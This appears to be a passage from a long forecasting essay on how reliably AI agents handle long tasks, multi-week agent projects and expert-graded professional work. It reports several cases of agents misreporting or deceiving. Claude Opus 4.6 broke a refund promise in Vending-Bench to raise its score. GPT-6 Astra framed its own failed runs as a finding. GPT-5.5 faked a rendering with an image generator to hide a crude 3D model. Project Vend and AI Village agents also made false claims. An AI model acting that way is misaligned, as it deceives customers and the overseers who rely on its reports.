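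Their finding still matters to employers, who can't tell which jobs to hand over if an agent's results change from one attempt to the next. Predictability would partly make up for this, because an agent that can detect its own uncertainty can ask for help. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of saying that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

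Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining questions, about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second guesses on 4% of them, fewer than 3% of the answers it gives are wrong. Someone relying on the first model has much more checking to do, even though both models know the same amount.

The wide spread suggests that language models don't have to guess frequently, and that developers can probably train a lot of the guessing away. But the AA-Omniscience figures only measure guessing when models recall facts, not when they act. A model that declines to guess a date of birth might still assume that it is in the right folder.

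### What carries over to the models of late 2026

Only the guessing rates come from leading models of autumn 2026. The table lists the newest agents tested for each of the other results.

| Result | Source | Newest agents tested |
|---|---|---|
| Success drops steeply beyond some task length | Wang, Bai and colleagues | GPT-5 versions, Claude 4 |
| Rankings change with task length, and simple notes don't help | Khanal and colleagues | Open models such as Kimi K2.5 |
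| Accuracy per step falls within a run | Mittal | Older models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini |
| Models lose their place in repetitive work | Willette and colleagues | Open models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning |
| Decisive mistakes come early and stay hidden | Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Agents rescue few of their failing runs when nothing signals an error | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
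| Repeated attempts give different results | Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

The exact rates are probably out of date. The best models' 50% horizon on METR's tasks has grown about elevenfold since GPT-5, so current agents are unlikely to collapse at the same task lengths as HORIZON's did. The collapse at 16 links in Mittal's study is even less informative about current agents, because the models tested were weaker still.

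Willette and colleagues' result may not hold in a different set-up either. They switched reasoning off, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals, reasoning stopped earlier errors from causing new ones. An agent with tools could also avoid the problem by writing a short program to process the rows.

The pattern of early, hidden mistakes is more likely to persist. Three groups found versions of it with different models, scaffolds and tasks, and in Zhao and colleagues' data, mishandled information was the largest cause of failure for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. The October results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that newer models still struggled when they got no signal that they had made a mistake. Short timelines are therefore more plausible for programming, where tests can provide that signal, than for tasks that require judgment.

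Most of these runs were also fairly short. Failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study averaged 42 steps, and the longest run that Rahman and colleagues examined had about 200. A month-long project could take many thousands of steps, with far more chances for later work to hide a mistake or reveal it.

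## What happens when agents run for days or weeks

Since early 2025, several groups have let agents work for far longer than in those laboratory studies, running shops, writing computer programs and working on mathematical proofs. The early runs often broke down in strange ways. By August 2026, a team of agents could finish a proof with about 30,000 parts after working for 11 days.

### Shops, simulated and real

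In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. No single decision is hard, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Wang, Wen and colleagues recount that every model in the original test had runs that broke down because the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

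The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run finished below the $500 it began with. In another, it wrongly decided that the business had failed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

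Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with a final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Both models could keep a simple business going for the simulated year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, which helped its score. Both models' results predate the models of autumn 2026.

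Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop. In Project Vend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day or so, it insisted it was a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

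In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and customers. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk the agents into bad deals. Vending-Bench scores probably overstate how well agents would run a real shop, because real customers, unlike most simulated ones, may test what the shopkeeper will agree to.

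The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage since April 2025, is an even looser setup. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work on a goal for days or weeks. The first four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in roughly a month, with some guidance from viewers. In late 2025 the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists without any check on their claims, and Sage found that most of the emails contained errors or made-up information.

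### Large programs by teams of agents

Software projects went better. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system. Carlini wrote none of it, but put a lot of work into the tests and the surrounding software.

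The compiler relied on another compiler, GCC, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

A month earlier Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had assigned hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. In about a week they wrote more than a million lines of code, though that number doesn't measure how much of the browser they finished. Outside programmers soon found that the published version didn't build, and that it used existing open-source libraries for some of the browser's parts. Cursor fixed the build within days, and the browser could then display simple pages recognisably.

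Both projects were demonstrations that a company chose for itself. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, is more systematic. An agent gets some example tests and a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, and has to write a program that behaves identically. In the first results, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, a task the researchers estimated would take an engineer two to 17 weeks without AI. It could not rebuild the largest programs. The task suits agents unusually well, because they can run the original program to find out what the new one should do in any case.

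### Mathematics from August to November 2026

The longest successful runs with detailed public records are in mathematics. Most end with a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In August Anthropic reported a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to try to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

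Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". The resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, gives him slightly more credit, for guiding the investigation. Without his second prompt, the run would have ended with 650 failures, so at least the decision to continue came from a person.

The run on Fermat's Last Theorem went on for much longer. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating the proof into Lean would take years. Between 7 and 17 August, dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in 13 million lines of code. Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens from a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates a cost of $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, and compares this with the human project's five-year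 grant of £1 million.

People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's log of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents had a published proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The run is very strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge plan, but weaker evidence that they can devise one.

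The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September, a group of about 10,000 agents found the first proof that this can happen. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agent started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version of the proof.

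People at OpenAI made several important choices along the way:

- They gave separate groups of agents the versions of the problem that called for a proof and the versions that called for a disproof.
- They added easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, on the related Euler equations, in about 50 hours.
- They took that success as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.
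- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others.
- They switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about work on the Euler equations by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's final proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. Even so, a rumour that a famous problem has been solved is useful, because it suggests that the problem is within reach.

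On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different proof-checking programs. It has no readable counterpart yet. Claude's explanation in ordinary language runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

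The division of labour was different here. In the letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge writes that he set the pair to combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided them to the matching situation for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers 41 days of collaboration, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. How long Claude worked without him, how many agents took part and what the work cost don't appear to be public, so the proof doesn't show that an agent stayed on course alone for six weeks.

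| Run | Length | Agents | Cost | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (January 2026) | about a week | hundreds | not public | goal and scaffold |
| C compiler (February 2026) | two weeks | 16 | just under $20,000 | tests and scaffold |
| Zeta function (August 2026) | a day and a half, after a failed first attempt | about 60 | about $1,600 at list price | the problem, encouragement |
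| Fermat's Last Theorem (August 2026) | 11 days | dozens | $300,000 at list price | published proof, scaffold, some priorities |
| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | about 10,000 | "millions of dollars" | choice of target, sharing of ideas between groups |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | 41 days of joint work | not public | not public | key ideas and direction |

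The list-price figures are illustrations because both models were internal, and the zeta function figure applies Fable 5.1's price to a different model. OpenAI gave reporters the Navier–Stokes figure, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It fits an estimate by the programmer Simon Willison, who calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

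### How such runs stay on course

If 10,000 agents shared the 130 billion tokens equally, each wrote about 13 million over the 88 hours, which is less than one long run of Vending-Bench. The Fermat run used about 200,000 output tokens per theorem. The record of what the team had proved and what was still missing had to last 11 days, but no single agent had to hold the whole project in its context window.

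Keeping that record turned out to be the hard part. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, describes its core as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. It works roughly as follows:

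1. An agent writes a statement that the final theorem needs, and posts it to the shared tree.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written.
3. An agent proves it, perhaps by relying on smaller statements, which also go into the tree.
4. Lean accepts or rejects the proof. If Lean accepts it, any agent can build on the statement without reading the proof.
5. The next agent looks at the tree to see what is still open, and picks something.

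An agent that starts fresh can therefore learn within minutes what to do next, without inheriting an earlier agent's confused reasoning. Carlini's compiler team used a cruder version of this setup. Each agent ran in an endless loop of new sessions. In each session, it read the notes and code left by earlier ones and claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder so no other agent would take it. Cursor also found that it needed regular fresh starts, because agents drifted or fixated on one approach.

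Fresh sessions help only if the notes are right, and tests are the main protection against wrong notes. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 99.99% chance of being correct and nobody checked them, the chance that all were correct would be about 5%. Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, so mistakes slow the work but don't build up.

However, Lean doesn't detect when the statement an agent is trying to prove is false, and an agent could waste days on one. The log of the Fermat run records several false statements. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. On day nine, agents corrected a false statement and finished the whole branch that depended on it in under three hours.

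The log also shows agents being careful about claiming success. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the team that an independent recheck was still to come, because the platform checks each piece separately. This contrasts with the fabricated successes in the laboratory studies. But Claude itself chose most of the excerpts in the log, so they can't show how often agents behaved this well. The agents were also poor at estimating time. One step they had estimated would take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes.

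Some work is hard to divide among agents. Carlini's agents made quick progress while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler only a random few, so that each agent met different bugs. Cursor first gave all its agents equal status, and found that 20 of them got about as much done as two or three and avoided difficult tasks. It got better results by making some agents planners and others workers, with a judge to decide whether to continue.

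### Whether the scaffold's coherence counts

One could object that the coherence in these runs came from the scaffold, not the model. Chen and colleagues define coherence as acting consistently with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan, and in the Fermat run most of that picture was in the tree. They also note that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and they consider how much ability belongs to each one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

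Whether a model works alone or relies on other software matters less than it seems for predicting what a company will be able to do in 2028. People also use notebooks, issue trackers and colleagues to keep track of a year-long project, and nobody subtracts these when judging whether an engineer can finish the job. Likewise, a model that needs some fairly simple software to finish a month's work can still do that work for a company.

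The model still has to be good enough to use the scaffold. Carlini had also tested earlier models by having them write a C compiler. Claude Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites but failed on real, large programs, whereas Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. The compiler project needed a better model, while the Fermat project needed a better scaffold. A forecast based only on the progress of models could easily be too slow if scaffolds are also improving.

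The distinction matters more for forecasts about other kinds of work. Prove2Me works because mathematics can be divided into statements and Lean can check whether each one has been proved. Nobody has an equivalent for running a sales department, where "the customer is happy" may be true in March and false in June. Somebody has to build the scaffold for each new field. AI can write much of the software, but in some fields there may be nothing the scaffold can check mechanically. The shops are closer to ordinary work in this respect, and their results are much worse than those for the proofs, though they also come from older models.

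Scaffolds also introduce new failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then gave a final answer that no agent had written. They also cite work showing that when current software restores an agent to an earlier state, the agent can repeat actions it had already taken, including payments. Repeated actions are harmless when an agent is working on a proof but could be expensive in office work.

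### What selected successes leave out

A single success in August 2026 was enough to show that language-model agents can complete a project lasting more than a week, with steps that depend on each other and a result that can be checked. It gives hardly any information about how often such projects fail. A company that finishes nine projects will make nine announcements, whether it tried ten or a thousand.

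Some failures are public. In August, Claude failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the zeta result was a by-product of that attempt. In September, OpenAI launched agents at all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. OpenAI took agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so one in six isn't a fair success rate. Still, even with the same model and a budget of millions of dollars, the result depended on which problem the agents worked on.

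A few projects report every attempt. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that predates the autumn results, solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, or about 2.5%. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, or about 9%. The Decoder reports that the successes were concentrated in areas where Lean's library is mature and problems break down into manageable parts. Newer systems would surely do much better, but their successes could still be concentrated in the same kinds of areas.

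These are also open research problems, so a low success rate on them wouldn't mean a low rate on ordinary jobs. A 9% success rate would be outstanding for a mathematician working on unsolved conjectures but unacceptable for an accountant preparing tax returns. Because MirrorCode and Vending-Bench fix their tasks in advance and count the failures, they are more informative about ordinary jobs than the famous proofs are.

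On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each of which, according to Häggström, solved a well-known and important open problem. That number is astonishing whatever the failure rate was, but the system's reliability depends on how many attempts it made. With 1,000 attempts, it would have succeeded about 72% of the time, so people could give it a problem and expect an answer. With 50,000, it would have succeeded about 1.4% of the time.

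## How models do on real work graded by experts

Most paid work can't be checked automatically, the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, so someone who knows the job has to judge whether the result is acceptable. Several groups have now tested AI models this way. The models usually fail on most of these tests, although their scores have risen quickly.

### A research organisation's own tasks

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general ability, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

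Epoch had published a similar test in October, using older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

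Epoch scored the models' output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A score of 65% can be far from finished work. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real requirements aren't independent, so the relationship is less steep. But the average score could still rise a long way before Epoch could hand over much work, and then many more tasks could become possible to hand over within a short time.

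That has already happened with one task. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test useful but also makes the average score understate progress.

The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

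A new researcher could easily set the limit too low, but reporting the result as a discovery is worse, because someone who read only the report would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The same habit of acting on an unchecked assumption ruined many of the runs in Zhao and colleagues' study. Here it appeared in a newer model, and no error message exposed it.

The test is small, and Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. The test is better evidence about whether a company could leave such work to a model unsupervised, which Epoch could not do as of November.

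Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that the organisation plans to repeat such tests because trying the same regular work tasks at intervals would show how fast AI is improving at an actual job. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried this in February, AI failed all of his tasks, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

### Research judgment

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included judgment tasks related to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, and in another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

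In the same summary, METR is milder about newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, describing them as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design may be able to clear the bar and still not be useful if the bar is for competent work, while a useful evaluation has to be one that METR wants to build. On that reading, the best models went from poor to passable in a year but did not yet have ideas that METR's researchers would want to spend time on.

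The result on philosophical arguments is harder to interpret because they have no answer key. The score presumably depends on how closely a model agrees with people whose judgment METR trusts, so a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would lose points. The evaluation designs are more relevant to timelines, since designing evaluations is part of AI research.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested research judgment with a task that a program can score. Agents had to invent a method for training AI models that would match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper's method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but the best achieved only 15% of the gain.

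The comparison is harsh because the paper was a published success. Many other researchers presumably tried to improve training in the same period and failed without publishing. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of the full gain. But to replace a company's research staff, AI would have to produce the occasional success, and 15% on one problem is little evidence of how often it would.

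The result also complicates the distinction between verifiable tasks and judgment tasks. Anyone can measure whether a training method works, but experiments cost too much for an agent to try every method, so the agent also needs research taste to choose which ones to try.

### Freelance projects and office documents

Two larger tests cover many professions, and their results look almost contradictory. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing legal briefs, spreadsheets and slides. Other professionals in the same field then compared an AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 initially did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

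The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

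GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on about 85% of GDPval's comparisons but on 6% of the freelance projects. The obvious explanation is that the freelance projects were longer. They took people almost 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, while GDPval's tasks took about seven hours on average.

But the Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects did not fall as human working time rose and, if anything, rose slightly. Models often failed at work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Length might still matter within each field. If coding projects are longer than music projects but suit AI better, a graph that pools them can look flat even though longer coding projects are harder than shorter ones. Either way, METR's time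 horizon can't predict which freelance jobs an AI will complete, and length is unlikely to explain most of the gap with GDPval.

The types of files required probably explain more of the difference. GDPval tasks mostly require text, tables and slides, which models can write directly. A freelance project on the index may require a 3D model, an animation or an architectural drawing, which the agent has to make with professional software. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

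How well a model does also depends on how much information it is given. GDPval's instructions are detailed, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened them and left the model to work out the context. For one of the freelance projects, a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, the client supplied only a recorded voiceover, so the worker had to invent everything on the screen.

The two tests also have different rules for passing. A GDPval grader picks the better of two documents, so a clear and well-formatted answer can win even if it shares a flaw with the expert's version. The freelance evaluators ask whether a paying client would accept the whole delivery. One architecture project required an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new bathroom, and a single bad part could make a client reject the whole delivery.

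On both tests, a model could be as good as human professionals and still score below 100%. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval and never tied, each would win half the time, so 85% is well above parity on those tasks. A second freelancer would probably also fail to match the first on some of the 240 projects, but that explains only part of the gap between 15.8% and 100%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval for a different reason. Tests like it choose fields by their share of the economy, but they expect AI to have most of its impact in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and AI research. This is a reasonable choice for a forecast about automated AI research. It is less suitable for a forecast about AGI because it leaves out government and property, where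 models might lag.

Their November results also suggest that models are not always strongest where programs can check the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly on software engineering, the field with perhaps the most automatic tests.

### When AI grades the work

Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated one. It opened both deliveries in the relevant software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems was close to the human graders' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for human graders.

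A plausible cause of the mistakes is that current agents are weak at operating 3D software, which hurts both their work and their grading. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes.

The automated grader still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can track relative progress. Using its scores for training would be much riskier, because that would reward convincing fakes.

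### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, work that passes automated tests may not be ready to use. In August 2025 METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR found that none of it could be merged (added to the project) as it stood. It typically lacked documentation, included too few tests or was untidy.

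METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a program checks each fix by running the project's tests. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written fixes and say which they would merge. After correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

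The correction matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes METR showed them, all of which the projects had actually merged. A rejection therefore partly reflects the grader's taste, whether a person or an AI wrote the fix. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments on a rejected fix and try again. METR didn't claim that the agents would have failed if given the same chance.

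The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones do better by stricter standards. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, requires code to be good enough for software in commercial use. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports Anthropic's figures for the hardest part, where GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%. Anthropic was reporting on its own models and a competitor's, and even by its figures Fable 5 failed more than two-thirds of these tasks.

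### Whether judgment keeps up

In July 2026 Wiblin listed the nature of the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Nobody disputes that the gap exists, but people disagree about whether progress on verifiable tasks also brings progress on judgment and, if so, how long that takes.

Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning mostly helps with verifiable tasks. If judgment improves mainly through other, slower kinds of training, the gap between verifiable tasks and those that need judgment will widen as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. In April, Epoch AI similarly cautioned that the faster progress it had found might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

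Some evidence suggests the gap is widening. In METR's merge study, the share of fixes that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by nearly ten percentage points a year, though METR was less sure of this trend than of the gap itself. Naam writes that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete for its staff with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply.

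METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's figures come from requests that employees choose. As models improve, people tend to stop checking the easy requests and start trying harder ones, so success at a given task length could stay flat while the models got much better. This probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown, but it makes the growth rate less trustworthy than the gap.

The more optimistic view is that judgment also improves, but later. METR's verdicts on evaluation design became more favorable within a year. Mollick (2026) goes further in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it for the most impressive thing he could show his readers and got a video with a twist ending, which he thought showed judgment as well as creativity. He writes that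 the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

Mollick's request let the model choose what to make, so it could pick something it does well, which employees rarely get to do. Epoch's designers needed a particular chart in a particular style, and the previous Fable model fell short on that kind of request. These observations can both be right, and together they suggest that models are better at showing good taste of their own than at adapting to someone else's.

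Comparing the same models on different work gives stronger evidence for the optimistic view. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ranked in the same order on FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 on both. If training on code improved only coding, there would be no reason to expect a similar jump in architecture and animation. However, three models are too few to establish a rule, and developers may have trained Fable 5 directly on design work.

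Whether models gain better judgment from training on code or from direct training matters less for timelines than for how many kinds of work they can do well. A company that needs a good researcher in 2028 could use a model trained either way. But direct training requires examples and trustworthy scores for each kind of work, so models could lag for years in fields that AI companies ignore.

### How fast the scores rise

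Only a few tests of this kind have results from different dates, and most changed something in between.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| METR's evaluation design | "clearly below the bar" (a year earlier) | "borderline above the bar" (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
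| Epoch AI's own tasks | failed all (February 2026) | 65% of requirements (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

Odds (successes per failure) are a fairer way to compare the first two rows than percentages, which move slowly near zero and near 100%. On GDPval the odds rose about sixfold in eight months, from 0.9 to 5.6. On the Remote Labor Index they rose about sevenfold in eight months, from one success per 39 failures to one per five. Both doubled roughly every three months.

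Scores on the two tests are far apart but have risen at nearly the same pace, as the optimistic view predicts. If that pace held, the Remote Labor Index would reach GDPval's starting score of about 48% around January 2027, some 17 months after GDPval did. It would reach 90% in autumn 2027.

That extrapolation is probably too fast, because the Center for AI Safety changed its scaffold along with the models. Agents now have up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises each draft until it approves the draft or the money runs out. Agents working without a critic tended to overrate their own output. Adding a critic is a one-time change, so this part of the gain won't repeat. If the scaffold accounts for half of the doublings, the index would reach 50% in about August 2027 and 90% in early 2029.

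These two estimates can already be tested. Under the faster one, a leading model from November 2026 should complete almost 40% of the freelance projects, compared with about 26% under the slower one. A score still near 16% would be good evidence that progress on this kind of work had stalled even as time horizons kept growing.

There are no comparable numbers for research judgment. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is real progress, but it can't be expressed as a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher depend on this skill, and they set a much higher bar for it than METR does.

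## Whether models can learn a job as they do it

Some people think the main thing separating current models from AGI is that they can't learn on the job. In a test by Epoch AI, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart. A new designer at Epoch would soon learn from colleagues not to do that, but Claude would have the lesson only in written notes.

### The case that learning is the missing piece

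Patel gave a widely read version of the argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to produce the podcast, on jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. His main complaint was that they did not improve as he used them. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he could only try to improve a model's work by rewriting its instructions.

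He compared this to teaching the saxophone by making each student leave after their first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become.

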